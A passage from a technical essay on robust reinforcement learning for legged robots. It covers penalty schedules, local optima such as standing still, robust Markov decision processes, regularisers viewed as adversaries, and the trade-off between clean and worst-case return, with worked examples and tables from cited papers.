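for following a commanded velocity $v_{\text{command}}$, where $v$ is its actual velocity, including its rate of turning. Standing still earns a good deal under this formula. If the command is to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second, a stationary robot gets 78% of the maximum. Averaged over the full range of commands used in training, it gets about 32%. Walking can therefore add only the remaining 68%, and it brings penalties for power use, foot slip, body tilt and jerky movement.

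Aractingi and colleagues found that the robot could learn to ignore its commands and stand still, so they multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose linearly from 0 to 1. They compared several training set-ups, running each three times. Robots trained with the schedule ended with a higher average reward and varied less between runs. Those trained without it kept their penalties low but followed commands poorly. The penalties were at full strength by the end in both cases, so the lower reward means that the robots trained without the schedule were stuck in a local optimum.

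The penalty schedule was not enough by itself, though. The successful robots trained on rough ground only in the last 1,000 of about 10,000 iterations. Another group had the same schedule but trained on rough ground from the start, and these robots also incurred low penalties and followed commands poorly. Robots trained without penalties followed commands very well, but their total reward was very low once the penalties were counted.

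### The final weights still matter

Phasing the penalties in changes how training proceeds but not the final objective. Aractingi and colleagues varied the final weight on the power-use penalty and tested the robots in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second.

| Power weight | Average power (watts) | Velocity error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
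| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

As the penalty weight rose, the robots used less power but followed commands less accurately. The paper reports that training fails at weights above 10, but the robot trained with a weight of 20 was evidently still walking, since a stationary robot would have had an error of about 1.5.

Training can also succeed without a schedule if the fixed penalty weights are well chosen. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes more than 70 training runs on a simulated quadruped. One run with heavy penalties on body height, tilt and contact forces ended with an average reward of −0.85, and the robot's body hit the ground in every episode. With moderate penalties, the reward was 65.6.

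Whether a penalty is too heavy depends on what else is in the reward. Later runs used the same heavy weights on height and tilt as the failed run, but produced some of the project's most accurate walkers. The contact-force penalty may explain the difference, because in the failed run it was five times the largest value tried in the later search.

In the same project, a second type of policy, called HIM, survived its episodes by standing still and earned a reward of 3.1, while a walking policy earned 65.6. Khandelwal and Gupta describe the reward settings as identical, but their table of runs lists default weights for HIM and moderate penalties for the walker, so the two rewards may not be comparable. If the settings were identical, HIM's standing still would be a clear example of a local optimum.

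### Waiting until the last second

Discounting can also make a robot stand still. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away. The robot was rewarded for being near the target only in the last second, but was penalised throughout for torque, collisions and abrupt movement. The robots learned to wait, then run for the target at the last moment.

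Suppose a robot earns the same reward whether it reaches a target by walking steadily for five seconds or by waiting for four and sprinting in the fifth. The walk incurs an effort penalty of 1 per second, and the sprint incurs a penalty of 10, twice the walk's total. If each second's penalty is spread evenly over 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted penalty is 1.84 for the steady walk but only 1.06 for the sprint. Waiting is therefore the true optimum of the discounted objective, and phasing the penalties in would not change that.

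Rudin and colleagues instead changed the objective by adding a stalling penalty of 1 whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. In the example above, a penalty of slightly more than 0.45 for each second of waiting would make the steady walk the better choice. The penalty depends on the robot's speed but not its direction, so a robot could in principle avoid it by pacing back and forth.

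A reward that arrives only at the end gives an untrained robot little guidance, so the researchers also gave the robots a bonus early in training for moving towards the target. They removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum, so that it could not distort the final policy. The trained robots climbed steps of 0.4 metres, compared with 0.22 metres for robots trained to follow a commanded velocity. This result reflects the whole approach and does not show how much the stalling penalty contributed.

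Penalties can also depend on the robot's progress. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal to place its feet on a sequence of chosen spots. The penalties for misplaced feet started at zero and grew with a difficulty level, which rose if the robot completed at least ten stages of the sequence in an episode and fell if it completed fewer than five. This schedule lowers the penalties when the robot struggles, whereas one based on time alone keeps raising them even if the robot has not learned to walk. Atanassov and colleagues tested the effect of several parts of their method, but not of this schedule.

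### When an episode can end early

Training episodes usually end if the robot falls over, which can give it another way to avoid penalties. Suppose a clumsy robot's penalties exceed its rewards by 0.1 per step, and it has 100 steps left. Without discounting, it would lose another 10 by carrying on and nothing more by falling. The failed run that Khandelwal and Gupta describe fits this pattern, although a robot that had never learned to balance would look the same.

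One remedy is to penalise the robot for ending the episode. Hwangbo and colleagues gave a penalty of 1 for hitting the ground with the body or exceeding a joint limit, and tuned the other penalties accordingly. At their discount factor of 0.9988, a steady loss of 0.0012 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1 over an endless episode, so falling would still give a better return than continuing if the expected total loss were greater than 1.

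*GeCCo* gives the robot a bonus for every step it survives and ends the episode if it makes no progress for eight seconds, so a robot that stands still for too long loses its future bonuses.

The opposite problem can arise when breaking a safety limit reduces future rewards. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm using a method called Constraints as Terminations. When the robot breaks a limit, such as a maximum joint speed, the method multiplies its current and later rewards by $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation. If the robot earns a task reward $r^+$ and pays a penalty $c\psi$ for using power $\psi$, its reward at that step becomes

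$$(1-\delta)\,(r^+ - c\psi)$$

The factor shrinks the penalty as well as the task reward. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, a violation with $\delta = 0.25$ raises the net reward from −2 to −1.5. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that this encourages the robot to break its limits, because forceful movements tend to use power and cause violations. The argument is right when the current reward plus all expected future reward is negative, but a violation reduces that total when it is positive. The problem is therefore most likely to affect an untrained robot facing heavy penalties.

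They propose making every term in the reward non-negative. Instead of paying a penalty for using power, the robot earns a reward for saving it:

$$e^{-\psi/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant that sets the scale. The reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power use rises. Since no reward is negative, the robot cannot gain by ending an episode early or shrinking its future rewards.

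This removes the incentive to fall but not the incentive to stand still, because a motionless robot uses little power and collects nearly the full power-saving reward at every step. The formula does limit how much a clumsy robot can lose by moving. With a weight of 0.5, even violent thrashing lowers the reward by at most 0.5 per step compared with using no power, whereas an ordinary penalty has no such limit. But the reward curve is nearly flat at high power, so a thrashing robot gains little by thrashing slightly less.

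Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also phased in the safety limits to keep the robot from becoming too cautious early on. For limits that the robot could break briefly, they raised the maximum $\delta$ from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training. A robot that broke such a limit as badly as possible for ten steps would keep about 60% of its later reward under the initial maximum and about 6% under the final one.

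### Starting with small perturbations

Perturbations can also lead a robot to stand still. An untrained robot gains little by moving, and false readings or motor faults may cancel that gain. Liu and colleagues increased the size of the false readings linearly during adversarial training because, they note, a strong adversary at the start may stop the robot from exploring and make it too conservative. The gradual increase may be one reason why their adversarially trained robots kept moving while some of the regularised ones collapsed, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

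The schedule for perturbations need not match the one for penalties. Hwangbo and colleagues used a single factor for both, but Aractingi and colleagues found that training worked better when the noise increased more slowly than the penalties. The Solo12 robot could then learn to walk and refine its gait before it had to cope with the full noise.

If a task is impossible under the full perturbation set, enlarging the set gradually does not make it possible. In the two-sided task from earlier, if the sensor's error rate rises slowly from zero, the agent will at first learn to follow the sensor. Once the error rate passes 50%, following the sensor loses reward on average, so waiting is better, however slowly the rate rose.

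Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, tied the perturbations to the robot's performance. Their simulated robots first learned to walk from recordings of expert behaviour. They then practised with motor faults that changed each command by up to 30%, or 50% for the ant. A fault occurred with probability $q$, which changed after each evaluation:

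$$q_n = q_{n-1} + \eta\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1})$$

Here $\bar R_n$ is a running average of the robot's score, and $\eta$ sets how strongly $q$ responds. Adding up these changes gives $q_n = q_0 + \eta(\bar R_n - \bar R_0)$, as long as $q$ stays between 0 and 1. The probability of a fault depends on how much the robot has improved since practice with faults began. If faults become so frequent that the score drops, $q$ falls again.

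The table compares this adaptive schedule with a fixed probability and with one that rises linearly. Each cell gives the score without faults, then the score under the most damaging faults the researchers found. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Robot | Fixed, 1 million steps | Linear, 1 million | Adaptive, 1 million | Linear, 3 million | Adaptive, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
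| Hopper | 84.3 / 83.5 | 95.1 / 30.7 | 100.2 / 87.9 | 76.5 / 79.1 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 89.7 / 55.3 | 91.7 / 58.7 | 89.0 / 63.4 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
| Ant | 130.0 / 91.6 | 125.0 / 84.6 | 124.8 / 98.2 | 123.7 / 117.7 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

After 3 million steps, the linear and adaptive schedules had similar scores under faults, but the adaptive one had better clean performance on all three robots. Ayabe and colleagues had given both schedules the same average exposure to faults. They suggest that the linear schedule gradually filled the robot's stored experience with faulty episodes, so the robot practised normal walking less. The size of the advantage on Hopper is uncertain, because the adaptive robot's clean score had dropped to 75.0 at 2 million steps before recovering to 97.5.

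They also trained robots under faults from the beginning. When tested without faults, these robots scored only about 34 on both Half-Cheetah and Ant, while robots that had learned to walk first and then practised at a fixed fault probability scored 89.7 and 130.0 respectively. This suggests that learning the task before facing strong perturbations helps, although the more successful robots had also trained for 5 million steps on expert recordings.

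## Does preparing for the worst case make a policy too cautious?

Enlarging a perturbation set gradually can help a robot learn, but someone still has to choose its final size. A policy that prepares for the worst case in a large set may give up a lot of reward. That is sensible if the worst case could happen, but some sets include impossible cases, often because including them makes the calculation easier.

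### A game against nature

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule of an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible rules, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the problem as a game. The designer picks a policy, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the rule from the set that gives this policy its lowest return. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return, as in the general form of robust training described earlier.

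Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a wet floor. Running earns 10 if the robot stays upright and −10 if it slips, while walking always earns 4. If the probability of slipping is $p$, running earns $10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$ on average. The designer estimates $p$ at 0.1 but allows for an error of up to $\epsilon$. In the worst case, $p$ is $0.1 + \epsilon$ and running earns $8 - 20\epsilon$ on average. This is less than walking earns when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.2, so a policy chosen for its worst case will then walk.

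| Allowed error $\epsilon$ | Worst-case return of running | Choice with the best worst case | Return of that choice if $p$ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Run | 8 |
| 0.1 | 6 | Run | 8 |
| 0.19 | 4.2 | Run | 8 |
| 0.21 | 3.8 | Walk | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | Walk | 4 |

At $\epsilon = 0.21$, the robot gives up half its clean return to raise its worst-case return by 0.2. If walking could also fail, with a worst-case return below zero, a large enough uncertainty set would make standing still the best choice.

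This calculation does not depend on how likely each model is. A slip probability of 0.31 counts fully even if the designer considers it a one-in-a-million possibility. Some objectives discussed later average over models instead.

A robot may also be able to find out which model it faces. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent in effect chooses repeatedly between two buttons. One button always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the designer doesn't know which is which. Each choice and its result take two steps. The best policy without memory chooses at random every time, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its worst-case return is 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once and then sticks to the button that works gets 4.29. This advantage disappears if the possible models also include one where each button works half the time, because remembering the first result then doesn't help.

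### From uncertain reward to a regulariser

Solving such a game usually requires repeatedly finding the worst case for the current policy. For some uncertainty sets, a regulariser gives the same answer without this search.

Take an agent that makes one decision, after which the episode ends. The designer estimates that action $a$ earns $r(a)$, but the true reward may be lower by $\delta(a)$. Nature can choose any errors whose squares add up to at most $\alpha^2$. The agent's worst-case expected reward is

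$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \max_\delta \sum_a \pi(a)\,\delta(a)$$

Nature does the most damage by taking the most reward from the actions that the agent uses most, so that $\delta$ is proportional to $\pi$. The second sum then equals $\alpha\lVert\pi\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The worst case is therefore

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha\,\lVert\pi\rVert$$

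This is the ordinary objective minus a regulariser with weight $\alpha$. Derman, Geist and Mannor prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that the same penalty applies in each state of a longer task if each state has its own error budget $\alpha$.

The penalty is smallest for an agent that chooses uniformly at random. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate until $\alpha$ reaches 1. It takes that action 69% of the time at $\alpha = 2$ and only 57% at $\alpha = 5$. In a longer task with the same actions in every state, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the policy nearly uniform everywhere, which is a constant policy. The randomness is a correct response to the stated uncertainty set, though, because if the rewards may be wrong by as much as 5, an estimated difference of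 1 is weak evidence about which action is better.

### The adversary behind a policy regulariser

One can also start from the regulariser and work out which adversary it implies. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) do this for a broad class of objectives in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. They prove that a policy that maximises a regularised objective is also optimal for some altered reward. An imaginary adversary chooses that reward to make the agent's best return low, and incurs a penalty for departing from the original reward. The proof assumes that the transition rule is fixed, and that the objective is concave in how often the agent takes each action in each state and satisfies a technical continuity condition.

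Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, identify the possible rewards for several common regularisers. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$, with weight $\lambda$. In each state, the adversary can lower the reward of action $a$ by $\delta(a)$, or raise it if $\delta(a)$ is negative, as long as

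$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

For a single decision, the proof takes one line. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\frac{\delta(a)}{\lambda} - D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\delta(a)/\lambda}}{\pi(a)} \le \log \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\delta(a)/\lambda} \le 0$$

No allowed change can therefore lower the agent's expected reward by more than $\lambda D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, which is the regulariser. The change $\delta(a) = \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ lowers it by exactly that amount, so it is the worst case.

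In one example, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the reference policy picks each with equal probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the best regularised policy takes the first action 57% of the time. The adversary then lowers the first reward by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.16, which leaves both at 0.96.

Every policy earns 0.96 under the worst-case reward, so every policy is optimal for it. Husain and colleagues prove that the regularised policy is optimal for this reward, but that doesn't distinguish it from any other policy. The useful guarantee is that the regularised policy earns at least 0.96 whatever allowed change the adversary makes. An agent that always took the first action could earn as little as about 0.41.

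As $\lambda$ grows, the best policy approaches the reference policy $\pi_0$, so a heavily regularised agent behaves much like $\pi_0$. It will act almost at random if $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random, and it will mostly stand still if $\pi_0$ does, even though the mathematical guarantee still holds.

These equivalences do not cover Zhang and colleagues' regulariser, so a high weight on it does not correspond to a known set of altered rewards. Zhang and colleagues proved only an upper bound on how much return an attack can remove when their regulariser is used.

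### Is maximum-entropy training robust to changes in reward?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a popular form of regularisation, gives the agent a bonus for unpredictable actions. Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* describes an experiment in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. Ordinary training produced a policy that always took the same route, and it almost always hit an obstacle added after training. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked, so it withstood the change without becoming more cautious.

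The maximum-entropy objective has been proved equal to the worst-case return over a certain set of altered rewards, provided that rewards are finite and the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Yet the paper containing the proof also describes the method as "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on".

Brekelmans and colleagues reject this conclusion and trace it to a constant. With $n$ actions, the entropy bonus is

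$$\lambda H(\pi) = \lambda\log n - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

where $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the entropy and "uniform" means that every action is equally likely. Adding the bonus therefore leads to the same best policy as subtracting the divergence, but the guarantees differ. The condition on the adversary for the entropy bonus is

$$\sum_a e^{\delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

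If the adversary changes nothing, the left-hand side equals $n$, so the original reward is outside the set whenever there is more than one action. In the example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the entropy objective is 1.65, which no policy could earn from the original rewards. The divergence objective is 0.96, and the policy earns 0.97 from the original rewards.

The same constant also affects what happens when the regularisation weight $\lambda$ increases. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine argue in an appendix that stronger regularisation can make a policy less robust. Raising $\lambda$ moves the set further from the original reward under the entropy condition, whereas under the divergence condition the set grows around the original reward and always includes it.

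The divergence version is more useful to a designer because it covers the reward used in training. The two papers disagree about what a given policy guarantees, and settling that wouldn't change the policy. They are also closer in practice than they seem, since Eysenbach and Levine write in their main text that robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight. Raising $\lambda$ to enlarge the set still lowers the guaranteed reward.

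### Adding uncertain dynamics

Changing a reward affects one step, but changing a transition can leave the agent worse off for the rest of the episode. The penalty for uncertain dynamics therefore has to depend on the value of the states the agent might reach.

Derman and colleagues allow nature to alter the table of next-state probabilities in each state, again with a limit on the sum of the squared changes. The earlier argument then gives a penalty with two parts:

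$$\big(\alpha_r + \gamma\,\alpha_P\,\lVert v\rVert\big)\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_P$ limit the errors in reward and transitions, $\pi_s$ lists the action probabilities in state $s$, and $v$ lists the values of all the states. The method is called "twice regularised" because its penalty depends on both the policy and these values.

The regularised method's main advantage is speed. On a 5×5 grid, it took 0.02 seconds to calculate the worst-case value of a policy that chose its moves at random, while a conventional robust method took 54.8 seconds to get the same value. In *Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Men and colleagues extended the approach from planning with a known model to learning, and tested it on tabular and physical tasks.

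The proofs that this method converges assume very small errors. One condition requires $\alpha_P$ to be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$ for a task with $n$ states, which is about 0.001 for 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$. Another in effect requires every action to have at least probability $\alpha_P$ of leading to every state. A walking robot would not meet this condition because it cannot jump to the far side of a room. The method may still work when the conditions fail, but the proofs no longer apply.

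The set is also too large, because it includes changes after which the next-state probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose all 100 states pay a reward of 1 per step. The return is then 100 wherever the agent goes, so no valid change in the dynamics can reduce it. But with $\alpha_P = 0.001$ and one fixed action in each state, the formula gives a worst-case return of about 50, because it allows these impossible transition probabilities.

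Eysenbach and Levine also prove a result for uncertain dynamics, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case objective. The agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a bonus for states where the next step is unpredictable. The original reward must be positive, and computing the bonus generally requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

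### When nature can choose separately in every state

Most methods for robust Markov decision processes assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities in one state can take their worst values without restricting the possible values in any other state. The name comes from the fact that in a rectangle, any allowed horizontal position can go with any allowed vertical one. A stricter version of the assumption also lets the probabilities vary independently for each action.

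The assumption makes the problem much easier to solve because an algorithm can look for the worst case one state at a time and combine the results. For general sets, Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case.

Preparing for the worst case can also combine dangers that never occur together. Suppose a robot starts each day at station A or station B with equal probability and makes one trip. The wind is from the west with probability $p$ and otherwise from the east. At A, the robot's best action earns $1 - p$ on average. At B, it can wait and earn 0, or set off and earn $2p - 1$ on average. These rewards come from one of Grand-Clément's examples.

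| Wind | Best action at A | Setting off at B | Average if the robot sets off from B half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always west ($p = 1$) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always east ($p = 0$) | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |

If $p$ is the same at both stations, setting off from B half the time guarantees an average of 0.25. A rectangular set also allows a west wind at A together with an east wind at B, even though the two cannot blow at once. With that set, the best guarantee is 0, and the robot should always wait at B. If the robot always started at B, though, waiting would be the right response, because the wind there could be from the east every day.

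Estimation errors can add up in a similar way. Suppose a robot must cross 100 patches of floor, and engineers estimate a 10% chance of slipping on each, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the rectangular set allows every probability to be two standard errors higher at once, the expected number of slips could be as high as 16. But if the errors are independent, they mostly cancel. The standard error of the total is only 0.3 slips, so two standard errors above the estimate is 10.6. Planning for the worst case in the rectangular set could therefore keep the robot at home because of a danger that is almost impossible.

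The rectangular worst case can be close to the real one when a shared cause makes every state worse. If the engineers tested the floor on a dry day and it has since rained, all 100 patches may be more slippery than they thought, and 16 slips may be realistic. A rectangular set is too pessimistic when the shared cause helps the robot in some states and harms it in others.

### Transitions with shared causes

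Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, represent shared causes directly. In their model, the next-state probabilities for every state and action are a mixture of a few underlying factors:

$$P(\cdot|s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i(s,a)\, w_i$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a list of next-state probabilities. Nature can alter each factor independently but can't change the mixing weights $u_i(s,a)$, so altering one factor changes the transitions in every state that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that an efficient algorithm can still find the best robust policy, so rectangularity across states isn't always necessary.

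They tested the model on an invented medical problem. A patient moves between five states of health and may die, and in each state a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Lower doses earn more reward while the patient is alive. The table compares a policy made for the factor set with one made for a rectangular set. Rewards are scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 under the estimated model.

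| Largest allowed change in a probability | Ordinary policy: worst case in factor set / rectangular set | Factor policy: estimated model / worst case in factor set | Rectangular policy: estimated model / worst case in rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.3 / 45.8 | 100.0 / 50.3 | 91.5 / 52.1 |
| 0.07 | 41.7 / 37.4 | 92.9 / 42.3 | 91.4 / 44.4 |
| 0.09 | 35.6 / 31.5 | 92.9 / 36.6 | 89.6 / 38.7 |

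At the smallest uncertainty level, preparing for the factor set did not lower performance under the estimated model, because the ordinary policy already had the best worst case. Preparing for the rectangular set lowered it by 8.5 points. At higher levels, the difference was much smaller.

The worst-case columns do not show which policy is safer, because each policy is evaluated against its own uncertainty set, and neither set contains the other. The factor set cannot lie inside the rectangular one, because its best worst-case reward would then be at least as high, and at the highest level it is 36.6, compared with 38.7 for the rectangular set. The rectangular set cannot lie inside the factor set either, because the ordinary policy does worse in the rectangular set.

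Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested both policies on the same 10,000 random models, in which each transition probability could vary independently. The factor policy had the higher average at all three uncertainty levels, with 73.8 against the rectangular policy's 64.9 at the highest level. This comparison is fairer, but an average over random models is weak evidence of how the policies perform on rare and severe ones.

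In a second example, a factory has to decide when to repair a machine. The factor policy was identical to the ordinary one at every level tested. At the highest level, the rectangular policy lost 2.2 points under the estimated model and gained 1.2 points in the worst case.

The extra caution in these examples was mild, and none of the policies came close to abandoning its task. The factor model can also be too optimistic. Its mixing weights come from the estimated transition probabilities and stay fixed in the worst-case analysis, so if they are wrong, the uncertainty set may leave out a real danger.

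### One error budget for the whole reward function

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study uncertain rewards with known transitions. Instead of giving nature an error budget of $\alpha$ in every state, they give it one budget of $\alpha$ for the whole task. If the budget limits the sum of squared errors, the worst-case return is

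$$J(\pi) - \alpha\,\lVert d^\pi\rVert$$

where $d^\pi$ lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose a robot takes one fixed action in each state. The rectangular penalty is then $\alpha$ per step, however the robot divides its time. The coupled penalty is also $\alpha$ if the robot stays in a single state, but only $0.1\alpha$ if it divides its time evenly among 100 states. Under the single budget, a robot that stands still is more exposed because one wrong reward affects everything it earns. A robustness regulariser can therefore discourage standing still, although the coupled penalty might encourage pointless wandering if its weight is high.

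The usual robust recursion gives the rectangular answer even when the uncertainty set is coupled. It computes a policy's value in each state from its value in the states that follow, assuming the worst reward at every step. Because it treats each state separately, it allows the full budget in every state. Gadot and colleagues prove that the result is the value for the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled one. In a task with 100 states, that means 100 budgets instead of one. They therefore calculate the worst reward for the whole policy and improve the policy by gradient ascent.

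They compared the two approaches on a small task in which the test rewards came from a distribution with correlated errors. They trained policies with various values of $\alpha$, tested each on 1,000 sampled reward functions and averaged the worst 5% of results. The coupled method did better in these worst cases and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. This supports coupling more directly than the medical example does, because both methods faced the same test rewards.

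They also trained a simulated ant and a car that has to climb a hill, with a penalty for entering a certain region. When they moved the edge of this region far from its position in training, their method earned more reward than standard PPO. It also did better than an agent trained with varied penalty regions, even though their own agent was trained with only one.

### When the set justifies the caution

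The same estimate can justify different amounts of caution depending on how much data supports it. If the parcel robot slipped once in 10 trials, the estimated slip probability is 0.1, but a standard 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.45. Running would then earn only 1 in the worst case, so the robot should walk. If it slipped 10 times in 100 trials, the estimate is still 0.1, but the interval reaches only about 0.18. Running would then earn at least 6.4, so the robot should run. A designer who kept the old interval after collecting the new data would make the robot walk unnecessarily.

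Building the set from data also gives its size a clear meaning. Grand-Clément notes that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case return or more. Adding models that are very unlikely given the data can increase this confidence, but it usually lowers the return the designer can guarantee.

An uncertainty set of the right size can still include cases that cannot happen. The robot at station B waits because its set combines two winds that cannot occur together, and the formula for uncertain dynamics halves a return that no real change could reduce. In such cases the designer should remove the impossible combinations before deciding that the task is too dangerous. If waiting is still the best choice, the robot needs better information or a wider margin for error, and a different training algorithm will not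 help.

An agent can also be more cautious than its uncertainty set requires. With an allowed error of 0.1 in the slip probability, running earns at least 6 and walking earns 4, so the robot should run. If training still produces a robot that walks, the algorithm may have stopped at a local optimum, or the regulariser may penalise something other than the worst case the designer intended.

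## How much performance must robustness cost?

A policy that gives up reward may or may not become more robust. To distinguish these cases, we can plot each policy's clean return against its worst-case return. A policy is efficient if no other policy does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The efficient policies form a frontier, along which more robustness always means lower clean return. A policy below the frontier could improve on one measure without losing on the other.

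The same policy can be on the frontier in one problem and below it in another. In the two-sided task from earlier, suppose the agent follows its sensor with probability $q$ and otherwise waits. If an adversary can reverse every reading, the clean return is $q$ and the worst-case return is $-q$. Waiting is then on the frontier, because any gain in clean return lowers the worst-case return by the same amount. If the sensor is instead wrong 10% of the time, the return under noise is $0.8q$. Always following the sensor is then best on both measures, and waiting is far below the frontier.

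### Tracing the frontier

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), objected that worst-case planning treats the designer's best estimate as just one model among many. They scored each policy by a weighted sum instead:

$$\beta\, J(\pi) + (1-\beta)\, J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return under the estimated model, $J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)$ is the return under the worst model in the uncertainty set, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1.

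In the parcel robot example from the previous section, a small weight on the clean return changes which policy is better. With an allowed error of 0.21 in the slip probability, running earned 8 under the estimate and 3.8 in the worst case, while walking always earned 4. Walking is therefore better if only the worst case counts. If the clean return has weight $\beta$ and the worst case has the remaining weight, running scores $3.8 + 4.2\beta$. This exceeds 4 once $\beta$ is above 0.048, so a 5% weight on the clean return is enough to favour running.

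When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor prove that every efficient policy has the best score for some value of $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. This holds because an agent can mix policies, for example by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two. The mixture's clean return is the average of the two policies' clean returns. Its worst-case return is at least the average of their worst-case returns, because the mixture faces a single reward function, which may not be the worst one for both policies. The frontier is therefore concave, and each point on it is the best choice for some weighting of the two returns.

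If linear inequalities define the uncertainty set in each state, the frontier consists of straight segments. Xu and Mannor's algorithm follows it from one corner to the next, so the designer can see the whole frontier before choosing a policy. The algorithm's running time can grow exponentially in theory, though they report that it works well in practice.

They tried it on a maintenance problem in which an operator decides at each stage whether to replace a machine at a known price or keep running it. As the machine wears, both its running cost and the possible error in the estimate of that cost rise. The table gives the total costs at the two ends of the frontier.

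| Policy | Cost under the estimates | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated cost ($\beta = 1$) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Lowest worst-case cost ($\beta = 0$) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Accepting about 12% more estimated cost thus reduces the worst-case cost by about 12%. On average, each extra unit of estimated cost reduces the worst-case cost by 1.8 units. Because the frontier is convex, the first extra units reduce it at least as much as later ones, so a moderately robust policy may be a better trade-off than the most robust one.

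Xu and Mannor then tested each policy on 300 random draws of the running costs, with estimates that were correct on average. Policies with $\beta$ near 1 had the lowest average cost. When the measure heavily penalised large deviations, the more robust policies did better. An operator who fears an unusually expensive year may therefore prefer a more robust policy, despite its higher average cost, even if the estimates are unbiased.

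A designer can set a minimum worst-case return instead of choosing $\beta$, then maximise the clean return subject to that minimum, as Andam and colleagues propose for false observations. For example, an operator who needs a worst-case cost of at most 27 would pick the policy with the lowest estimated cost among those that meet this limit.

When $\beta$ is exactly 0, the best score does not guarantee an efficient policy. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for policies judged separately under each possible model, showing that at least one policy with the best worst case is efficient but others may not be. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 if it sets out and the route is open, and 0 if the route is blocked or it stays at home. Setting out and staying at home both have the best possible worst case, so a designer who considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer setting out. Any positive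 weight on the clean return breaks the tie in favour of setting out.

### Paying less by remembering

When transitions are uncertain, the policy with the best weighted score may have to depend on how the agent reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the score gives equal weight to the return under the estimated model and the worst-case return. An agent starts on path A or path B with equal probability. Path A leads to a reward of 10 under the estimated model, but to a junction in the worst case. Path B always leads to the junction. There, the agent can take a certain reward of 5 or try a route that gives 8 under the estimated model and 4 in the worst case.

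If the agent arrives from path B, the uncertain route is worth 6, the average of 8 and 4, so the agent should take it. If the agent arrives from path A, the estimated model must be wrong, since under that model the agent would never have reached the junction. Only the worst case matters there, so the agent should take the certain reward of 5 over the uncertain route's worst case of 4.

| Choice at the junction | Clean return | Worst-case return |
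|---|---|---|
| Always take the certain reward | 7.5 | 5 |
| Always take the uncertain route | 9 | 4 |
| Take the uncertain route only after path B | 9 | 4.5 |

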